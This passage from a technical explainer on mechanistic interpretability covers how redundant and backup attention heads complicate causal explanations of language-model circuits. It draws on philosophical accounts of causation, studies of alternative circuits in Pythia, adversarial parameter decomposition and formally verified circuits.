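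Muhumuza and Kalenzi measured how painting over the text in the corner changed the head's attention, but not how it changed the classifier's diagnoses. If the text does not affect the diagnoses, redundant heads cannot be preserving its influence. The table compares three explanations that fit the ablation results.

| Test | The three heads and others each carry the text's influence | Only other components carry it | The text does not affect the diagnosis |
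|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the three heads | No extra change in images with text | No extra change | No extra change |
| Paint over the text | Diagnosis changes | Diagnosis changes | No change |
| Paint over the text, but restore the three heads' original outputs | Original diagnosis returns | Diagnosis stays changed | No change |

The last test works like denoising an OR gate. If the heads' contributions add up instead, the original diagnosis might return only partly. The existing experiments cover only the first row, so they are not good evidence for redundancy. The rise from 5% to 10% isn't good evidence either, because removing more heads would usually cause more general damage. Removing three random heads from the same layers would show how much damage to expect.

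### Inputs that exploit a known circuit

Researchers can also use a circuit to predict which inputs will mislead a model. Wang and colleagues did this for the Mary-and-John task. They expected a second mention of the right name to confuse the circuit's detection of duplicates, so they added the sentence that raised the error rate to 23.4%. They acknowledge that someone could have found such simple examples without knowing the circuit.

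The prediction was only partly correct, since the model still preferred the right name in more than three quarters of cases. *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) examines prompts that repeat the right name two or three times. The original circuit behaved unexpectedly on these prompts, but its heads kept their usual functions. The circuit for a new prompt variant mostly reused the same components, with some extra connections into them. A correct description of what each head does on ordinary prompts may therefore not be enough to predict how the whole network handles a misleading one.

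Automated search can find failures that are harder to guess. *Detecting and Understanding Vulnerabilities in Language Models via Mechanistic Interpretability* (García-Carrasco, Maté and Trujillo, 2024) studies how GPT-2 small completes three-letter acronyms, such as adding "O" after "The Chief Executive Officer (CE". Patching experiments identified the three attention heads that matter most, all of which attend to the third word and copy its first letter.

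The researchers used gradients, not this circuit, to search a list of nouns for third words that made the model predict the wrong letter, and collected 1,000 failures. Words beginning with A were about six times as common among the failures as in the original prompts, and words beginning with S about three times as common. The circuit then helped explain the errors. When the right letter was A, all three heads lowered its logit relative to the strongest wrong letter, and head 10 in layer 10 lowered it by far the most. That head's output favoured Q for words beginning with either A or S.

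This looks like a common-cause failure, because three heads with the same function and the same source of information all pushed toward a wrong answer. However, the result is partly due to the search, which kept only prompts the model got wrong, where negative contributions are more likely. García-Carrasco and colleagues also measured what each head added to the output, which does not show whether removing head 10 would restore the correct letter.

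The same head is one of the eight documented backup name movers in the Mary-and-John circuit. A component can therefore provide redundancy on one task and be the largest source of certain errors on another. Counting the spare heads for one behaviour is little help in predicting how those heads will affect a different one.

Predicting which inputs will mislead a model should be easier when the circuit involved is small enough to understand completely. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) presents language models that OpenAI trained with most of their weights at zero. On a set of simple tasks, their circuits were about 16 times smaller than those of ordinary models with a similar training loss. Removing the few components in a circuit severely impaired performance on the task, so the small circuits were necessary as well as sufficient. These circuits are highly concentrated,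 but the results do not show whether misleading inputs affect the sparse models more or less than ordinary ones. Comparing both kinds of model on the same misleading inputs would test this directly.

### Redundancy can protect a fault

Redundancy preserves whatever the redundant components do, including the use of a spurious cue. Suppose the genuine evidence in an input adds 2.5 to the logit difference and a misleading cue subtracts 4, giving −1.5 and a wrong answer. The error may be easy or hard for an experimenter to remove, depending on how the network carries the cue.

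| How heads carry the cue | Intact | One head removed | Two heads removed | All carriers removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One head subtracts 4 | −1.5 | 2.5 | – | 2.5 |
| Four heads each subtract 1 | −1.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| Any one of four heads can subtract the full 4 | −1.5 | −1.5 | −1.5 | 2.5 |

In the last row, removing even three of the four heads has no effect. Self-repair would produce the same result if a dormant backup began to carry the cue after the main head was removed.

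Removing many heads also does harm, because most heads do something useful. If each removed head takes away 0.8 of the genuine evidence, removing the single carrier in the first row leaves a logit difference of 2.5 − 0.8 = 1.7, and the model answers correctly. Removing all four interchangeable carriers leaves 2.5 − 3.2 = −0.7, so the model is still wrong, now because it has lost too much of the genuine evidence. Ablation therefore cannot always remove a redundant fault without breaking the behaviour the fault interferes with.

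Changing the source of the cue avoids this problem. If all four heads depend on the same stamped text, painting over the text or correcting an earlier component that supplies them all stops all four at once. Spare components that share an input fail together when that input is misleading, but a single change can also repair them all. Training can also affect all the redundant components together, as when training on Chhabra and colleagues' corrupted sentences damaged both the primary and backup name movers. Muhumuza and Kalenzi recommend training X-ray classifiers on images without text so that no head learns to rely on it, but they have not tested this.

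## What redundancy means for mechanistic explanation

If any one of four heads can carry a misleading cue, removing one head does not correct the error, even though the heads produce it. A researcher who counts a part as a cause only when removing it changes the output would find no cause. Philosophers discussed this problem long before ablation experiments on neural networks, and their solutions correspond to different experiments on heads.

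### Overdetermination and preemption

David Hume wrote in 1748 that if a cause had not existed, its effect would never have existed either. David Lewis made this idea precise in 1973 by proposing that event B depends on event A if B would have happened had A happened, and would not have happened had A not happened. Mueller (2024) points out in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* that interpretability researchers rely on this theory whenever they change a component's activation and measure the effect on the output.

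Suppose two stones hit a window at the same moment, and either would have broken it. The window would have broken without the first stone, and also without the second, so by this test neither stone is a cause. Philosophers call this overdetermination. In preemption, the first stone breaks the window and the second flies through the empty frame a moment later. The window would still have broken without the first stone, because the second would have hit it, so the test doesn't count the first stone as a cause even though it plainly broke the window.

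Attention heads can produce both overdetermination and preemption. If heads A and B both copy "Mary" and either is enough for the right answer, they overdetermine it. If A copies the name and B is a backup that copies it only when A is missing, A preempts B. In both cases, the model still answers correctly after an experimenter ablates A.

Backups also make it risky to assume that the first step in a causal chain affects the last. Mueller uses the example of a hiker who sees a boulder rolling down a mountain, ducks and survives. Survival depends on ducking, and ducking depends on the boulder, but the hiker would also have survived without the boulder. Self-repair has the same structure. After an ablation, the right answer depends on the backup's output, and that output depends on the ablation, but the model would also have answered correctly without the ablation. Measuring each component's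 effect on the next is therefore not enough to show that the first one affects the answer.

### Mackie's INUS condition

J. L. Mackie proposed in 1965 that a cause is typically an insufficient but necessary part of a condition that is itself unnecessary but sufficient (INUS for short). A standard example is a short circuit that burns down a house. The short circuit needed oxygen and something flammable to start the fire, and those would not have been enough without it. Together, these conditions were sufficient but unnecessary, since a fallen candle could also have started a fire.

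Mechanistic Validity's *A10 — Regularity / INUS Conditions*, part of the documentation for a collection of interpretability tests, applies this idea to circuits. A minimal sufficient set is a group of components that produces the behaviour by itself and contains no smaller group that does. Suppose component D detects the repeated name, and either A or B then copies the other name. The model answers correctly when

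(D and A) or (D and B)

are working. The minimal sufficient sets are {D, A} and {D, B}. Heads A and B are both INUS conditions, while D is necessary outright because it belongs to both sets.

The critical failure point in this example is D, which belongs to both sets. The network can lose head A, which belongs to only one set, because B remains. This contradicts the documentation, which also describes components that belong to only one set as critical failure points.

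Mackie's condition solves the problem of finding no cause, but it doesn't distinguish overdetermination from preemption. The minimal sufficient sets are the same whether B is active in the intact network or becomes active only when A is removed. They show which heads could produce the right answer, but not which one did on a particular prompt.

### Holding other factors fixed

Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl proposed testing whether an effect depends on a possible cause while other factors stay fixed. In the stone example, we hold fixed that the late stone never touched the glass. Without the first stone, the window would then have stayed whole, so the first stone is a cause. For the heads, we fix B at its silent output from the intact run and then ablate A. The answer is now wrong, so A is a cause.

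Overdetermination is harder because B is active, and keeping it active hides the effect of ablating A. Under Halpern and Pearl's original definition, the experimenter may also set B to a value it did not have, within certain limits. With B off, ablating A changes the answer, so A is a cause, and by the same reasoning so is B. A later version by Halpern allows only actual values, so the two heads together are the cause and each is part of it.

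| Test | Both heads active, either enough | A active, B a silent backup |
|---|---|---|
| Ablate one head | Neither is a cause | Neither is a cause |
| Mackie's INUS condition | Both qualify | Both qualify |
| Halpern and Pearl's original definition | Each is a cause | Only A is a cause |
| Halpern's later definition | The pair is the cause | Only A is a cause |

Researchers have run the preemption test on GPT-2 small, though not under that name. They ablated the primary name movers and held the documented backups at the outputs they have in the intact model. Together, these steps removed only about a third of the primary heads' direct contribution, so seeing the full effect would have required holding more of the network fixed.

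### Degeneracy and identical copies

Biologists call it degeneracy when structurally different parts perform the same function. In a 2001 paper on complexity in biological systems, Gerald Edelman and Joseph Gally contrasted this with redundancy in a narrow sense, where the parts are identical. Degenerate parts can perform the same function in one context and different functions in another.

Two interchangeable parts can respond differently to the same change. In the genetic code, for example, the three-letter sequences GGA and GGC both stand for the amino acid glycine, so exchanging one for the other leaves the protein unchanged. But if a mutation changes the first letter to U, GGA becomes UGA, which ends the protein early, while GGC becomes UGC, which only inserts a different amino acid.

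The backup name movers in GPT-2 look more like degenerate parts than identical copies, since only some of them acted like name movers before the ablation. If the heads were identical, any prompt that made one fail would make them all fail. Degenerate heads may respond differently to the same prompt, but only if they also read different signals.

### Several explanations for one small network

Redundancy also lets several circuits reproduce the same behaviour equally well. In statistics, a model is identifiable if the data can determine its parameters uniquely. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether the usual criteria for a mechanistic explanation likewise allow only one explanation. They trained networks small enough that they could list every candidate explanation, using simple logical functions as the tasks. One network, with two hidden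 layers of three neurons, learned XOR, which is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true.

One common way to explain a network's behaviour is to find a circuit that reproduces it and then work out what the circuit's parts compute. Méloux and colleagues found many circuits that computed XOR without error, and several valid ways to read the neurons of a given circuit as logic gates.

Alternatively, researchers can propose an algorithm and look for neurons that match its intermediate steps. To test a match, they change a step in the algorithm, make the corresponding change to the neurons, and compare the outputs. More than one algorithm passed this test perfectly, and the same algorithm could match several different groups of neurons. For example, XOR can be computed as "at least one input, but not both" or as "the first without the second, or the second without the first". Both give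 the right outputs, but through different intermediate steps.

Different explanations often coexist harmlessly in science because they answer different questions or leave out different details. Méloux and colleagues ruled out this possibility by keeping the question and the type of explanation fixed. But their networks and tasks were very small, so their results alone don't show how serious the problem is in a language model.

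### Many circuits in Pythia

Bayat Makou and colleagues looked for the same problem in five Pythia language models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The models had to copy a token from earlier in the prompt. For example, after "A B C D", some unrelated tokens and then "A B C" again, the right answer is "D". The researchers kept this rule fixed and drew the tokens from four bands according to how common they were in the training text. A fifth condition mixed the bands.

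The researchers used ACDC, a method that removes connections one at a time as long as the model's predictions barely change. They ran it on three sets of prompts for each condition and model, which produced 75 circuits. They then grouped the connections by how many conditions they appeared in. The core consists of connections found in all five conditions, while band-specific connections appear in only one. The last two columns of the table show how much accuracy rose, in percentage points, when a band's specific connections were added to the core.

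| Model | Overlap, same band | Overlap, different bands | Gain on the same band | Gain on other bands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M | 0.80 | 0.76 | 12.2 | 9.9 |
| Pythia 160M | 0.59 | 0.56 | 30.4 | 28.2 |
| Pythia 410M | 0.45 | 0.43 | 45.0 | 43.4 |
| Pythia 1B | 0.48 | 0.47 | 51.3 | 48.5 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.39 | 0.37 | 75.6 | 73.3 |

Circuits from different bands overlapped slightly less than circuits from the same band, but this is weak evidence that the model handles rare and common words differently. Connections that seemed specific to one band helped almost as much on the others, and only 1% of them appeared in all three circuits for their band. Bayat Makou and colleagues call this phantom specialization, meaning that the circuits look specialized but their behavior does not reliably show it.

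A further test swapped the residual stream at the final token between prompts. In the four larger models, the output followed the transferred activations at least 94% of the time, whether or not the two prompts came from the same band. A smaller experiment on subject–verb agreement also found circuits with different connections that worked well on each other's prompts.

To check whether the methods were too crude to detect a real difference, the researchers also trained small transformers to use two separate rules. A token at the start determined whether the model had to copy from the prompt or answer from a memorised table. In six models, ablations confirmed that the rules used different components. Circuits for the same rule overlapped by 0.79 and circuits for different rules by 0.21, and connections specific to one rule did not help with the other. The methods can therefore detect separate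 mechanisms, at least when the separation is this clear. They could still miss a difference between token positions, because ACDC keeps or removes a connection at all positions at once.

The 75 alternative circuits appear to share an indispensable core of connections and differ in which optional connections they include. Removing all the connections in any one circuit left accuracy at 0.44% or less. If the model had contained a second complete circuit with no connections in common with the removed one, it would have kept working. Finding several sufficient circuits is therefore weak evidence that a behaviour would survive the loss of one.

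### What to report

When several circuits pass the same tests, the simplest choice is to report the smallest, which is easier to understand and lets a reader check that each part contributes. The smallest circuit shows one way to produce the behaviour, but it can mislead readers about what happens after damage. If parts A and B are interchangeable, the circuits {A} and {B} are equally small, so the choice between them is arbitrary. Someone who reads only about A would expect the behaviour to disappear when A is removed, although B can still produce it.

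A list of every minimal sufficient set would avoid this mistake. The behaviour survives an ablation if at least one set remains intact, so the full list predicts the result of any combination of removals, provided that extra components do no harm. But the list can be very long. A circuit with three stages and four interchangeable heads at each has 4³ = 64 minimal sufficient sets, and one with ten such stages has more than a million. Finding the sets also requires a search over combinations, and Mechanistic Validity lists its INUS test as planned but not yet written. When the alternatives have a regular structure, it is much shorter to describe each stage and say that any one of its heads is enough.

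This already moves toward a coarser explanation, in terms of a function instead of particular heads. In Pythia, some heads mark which token came before each position, and others use this information to find the earlier sequence and copy what followed. These heads were heavily represented in the core, so the description fits circuits that differ in many connections. At this level, researchers are also most likely to recognise the same mechanism in another model.

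A coarse description can hide gaps in an explanation. Many studies test a circuit by keeping every outgoing connection of each selected component, including connections that the search rejected. For the Pythia cores, this raised accuracy by 22 to 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the selected connections, so a core that looked almost complete in the first test was far from complete in the second. Describing a network by its algorithm doesn't guarantee a unique answer either, since Méloux and colleagues found several algorithms that matched the same network.

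Further tests can eliminate some candidate circuits. In a toy network in *Comparing Across Possible Worlds*, several groups of components scored perfectly on sufficiency and necessity. One group scored higher than the others when the tests also measured whether the rest of the network could restore the behaviour by itself and whether changing the rest could disrupt it. But versions of this group with different connections still tied on every test.

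Méloux and colleagues suggest that an explanation may not need to be unique if it predicts a model's behaviour or helps people control it. By that standard, the right level of detail depends on the prediction. A general account of copying is enough to predict the next word in an ordinary repeated sequence. Predicting what happens after an ablation requires an account that also includes the spare heads.

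### Explanations that survive adversarial ablations

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, by researchers at Goodfire, sets a stricter standard for which parts an explanation may leave out. Its method, adversarial parameter decomposition, divides a model's weight matrices into many simple pieces that add up to the original weights, apart from a small remainder. Each piece reads one direction in its input and writes one direction in its output. For every input, a second network assigns each piece an importance *g* between 0 and 1.

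The experimenter may multiply each piece by any number from its *g* to 1. A piece with *g* = 1 must therefore stay at full strength, while one with *g* = 0 can be kept, shrunk or removed. Training is designed to minimize the number of important pieces while keeping the model's output nearly the same, even when an adversary chooses the most damaging allowed combination of multipliers.

Most circuit tests remove everything outside the circuit at once, which is easier to pass than a test where an adversary chooses what to remove. Suppose someone invents a separate piece for each training example, designed to give the model's output on that example alone. Each piece works perfectly when all the others are removed, but together they are only a lookup table and don't show how the model handles a new example. An adversary can expose this by leaving in pieces from other examples that interfere. Under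 the stricter test, explanations of separate inputs can also be combined, so if one set of pieces explains one prompt and another set explains a second, the two sets together should work on both.

The method found about 10,000 pieces in use in a language model with 67 million parameters, of which an average of 205 mattered at each token. Randomly weakening the unimportant pieces raised the model's loss from 2.71 to 2.84, a level it had reached after about 27% of its training compute. Deliberate attacks did much more damage. After 20 steps of searching for the worst combination of pieces to weaken, the predictions diverged from the original by 0.83 (measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence), and after 160 steps by 25.3. The explanation therefore meets the standard only against a weak adversary. Complete resistance may not be desirable, because an adversary can exploit interference from idle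 circuits.

If we treat each of our two heads as a single piece, and either is enough to produce the right answer, the method would tend to report one head and omit the other. Under the rule, an explanation that includes only A passes, because the answer is right whether B is on or off. An explanation that includes only B passes for the same reason. One that includes neither fails, since the adversary can remove both, and one that includes both is larger than necessary.

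With a backup, the result can be even more misleading. If B fully compensates for the loss of A, an explanation that includes only B still passes, although in the intact network A supplies the answer and B writes nothing. Halpern and Pearl's test would correctly identify A as the cause. In practice, incomplete compensation would favour A. The method also does not have to divide a model by heads. Many of its pieces span several heads, so two heads in one layer that copy in the same way could share a piece.

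The adversarial rule works best when parts cancel. If one head adds 2 to the logit difference and another subtracts 2, removing both leaves the difference unchanged, but removing only one changes it. An ordinary test might therefore leave both heads out of the circuit, whereas the adversarial rule requires including both.

### Circuits with formal guarantees

*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* replaces sampled tests with mathematical proof. It places a copy of the circuit beside the full network, and a verification program calculates the largest difference between their outputs over a continuous range of inputs. If that difference stays within a chosen tolerance, the circuit is faithful everywhere in the range. A second guarantee covers a fixed input while the activations outside the circuit vary over every value they could take on a range of inputs.

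This second guarantee addresses a weakness of zero and mean ablation. In four small image networks, circuits found with these methods stayed faithful over the whole range of replacement values in only 33% to 63% of cases. Circuits found with the verifier always did, and were about the same size. But the proofs are slow. For a network trained on CIFAR-10, finding a circuit with guaranteed behaviour over a range of inputs took about 50 minutes on average, compared with a quarter of a second for a sampled search.

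The paper also distinguishes four meanings of "minimal", using a toy network with two binary inputs, *x*₁ and *x*₂. The network's six components compute *x*₂, *x*₁, *x*₁, *x*₁ XOR *x*₂, *x*₁ XOR *x*₂, and 0, and the network combines their outputs with XOR. Equal terms cancel in pairs, so the network's output is always *x*₂.

| Circuit | Grade of minimality | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Components 1–5 | Quasi-minimal | Removing at least one particular component breaks it |
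| Components 1, 2 and 3 | Locally minimal | Removing any single component breaks it |
| Components 2 and 4 | Subset-minimal | Removing any group of components breaks it |
| Component 1 | Cardinally minimal | No smaller circuit is faithful |

Component 1 is the smallest circuit because it computes *x*₂ directly, but it is a poor guide to how the network responds to damage. Removing component 2 from the full network leaves component 3 with nothing to cancel it, so the output becomes *x*₁ XOR *x*₂. Component 1 is therefore not an adequate explanation under the adversarial rule. The smallest circuit that passes is components 1–5, which has the weakest grade of minimality in the table. Only component 6, which always outputs 0, is safe to keep or remove in any combination.

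The conflict arises because adding a component to a faithful circuit can make it unfaithful. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* proves that this cannot happen if a circuit satisfies both guarantees, the replacement values cover the input range, and activations that are possible individually are also possible in any combination. Under these conditions, a search that removes components one at a time always ends with a subset-minimal circuit.

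For the two heads, the result depends on the range of replacement values. Suppose A and B each add 2 to the logit difference and the rest of the network subtracts 1, so the intact difference is 3, and the tolerance is 2.5. With B at zero, the difference is 1, which is within the tolerance, so A alone is a faithful circuit, and so is B alone. Each head alone has the strongest grade of minimality, while the pair has none of the four grades, because removing either head leaves a faithful circuit. The redundancy is visible only if the researcher also reports the smallest blocking set, {A, B}, which shows that both heads must be removed before the behaviour fails.

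If the range also includes prompts on which B copies "John", B could subtract 2 instead of adding 2. The difference would then be −1, which is outside the tolerance, so A alone would no longer be a valid circuit and the circuit would have to include both heads. A guarantee over a wider range can therefore require a head that looked optional under zero ablation.

### Predicting behaviour on new inputs

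A circuit that is faithful on ordinary prompts may not be enough to predict how the network will behave when the input changes. Two networks could have the same heads and numbers as in the last example. In the first, A and B both read signal *p*, which marks the repeated name. In the second, A reads *p* and B reads *q*, a different signal that carries the same information on ordinary prompts.

| Change | Both heads read *p* | A reads *p*, B reads *q* |
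|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 3 |
| A ablated | 1 | 1 |
| B ablated | 1 | 1 |
| Both ablated | −1 | −1 |
| New prompt removes *p* | −1 | 1 |
| New prompt reverses *p* | −5 | −1 |

Every ablation gives the same result in both networks, so a complete list of their sufficient circuits would not distinguish them. But when a new prompt removes *p*, only the network whose heads read different signals answers correctly. If the prompt reverses *p*, both fail, although by different amounts. To predict these results, an explanation must describe what each head reads, including heads that are unnecessary or inactive on ordinary prompts. It must also describe how the heads' outputs combine and what other evidence those outputs must outweigh.

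Circuits often leave out this information because researchers keep only components that affect the final answer. Mueller gives the example of Pythia 70M continuing a numbered list. An earlier circuit for this behaviour contained a feature that promotes the next item in a sequence, but did not show how the model computed that feature. Mueller repeated the search with the feature's activation as the target instead of the final answer. The new circuit contained early features that detect individual numbers, later ones that detect sequences of numbers, and others that detect increasing sequences. This suggests that the original feature responds mainly to numbers, which helps predict how it will handle other kinds of list.

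Tracing every such dependency would make most explanations too long to read. Mueller recommends searching with more varied data, then testing the explanation on separate data that differ in controlled ways. For the name task, that could mean moving the names, repeating one or adding an unrelated one. A researcher could use the circuit to predict the effect of each change before running the model, then check whether the predicted heads produce the errors.

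Formal guarantees can cover every input within a stated range, but current verification programs cannot handle the largest models, and the image experiments covered only small changes to known pictures. A guarantee also establishes only that the circuit matches the network, not that the answer is correct. If a prompt causes both A and B to produce the wrong name, a perfectly faithful circuit will give the same wrong name as the model.
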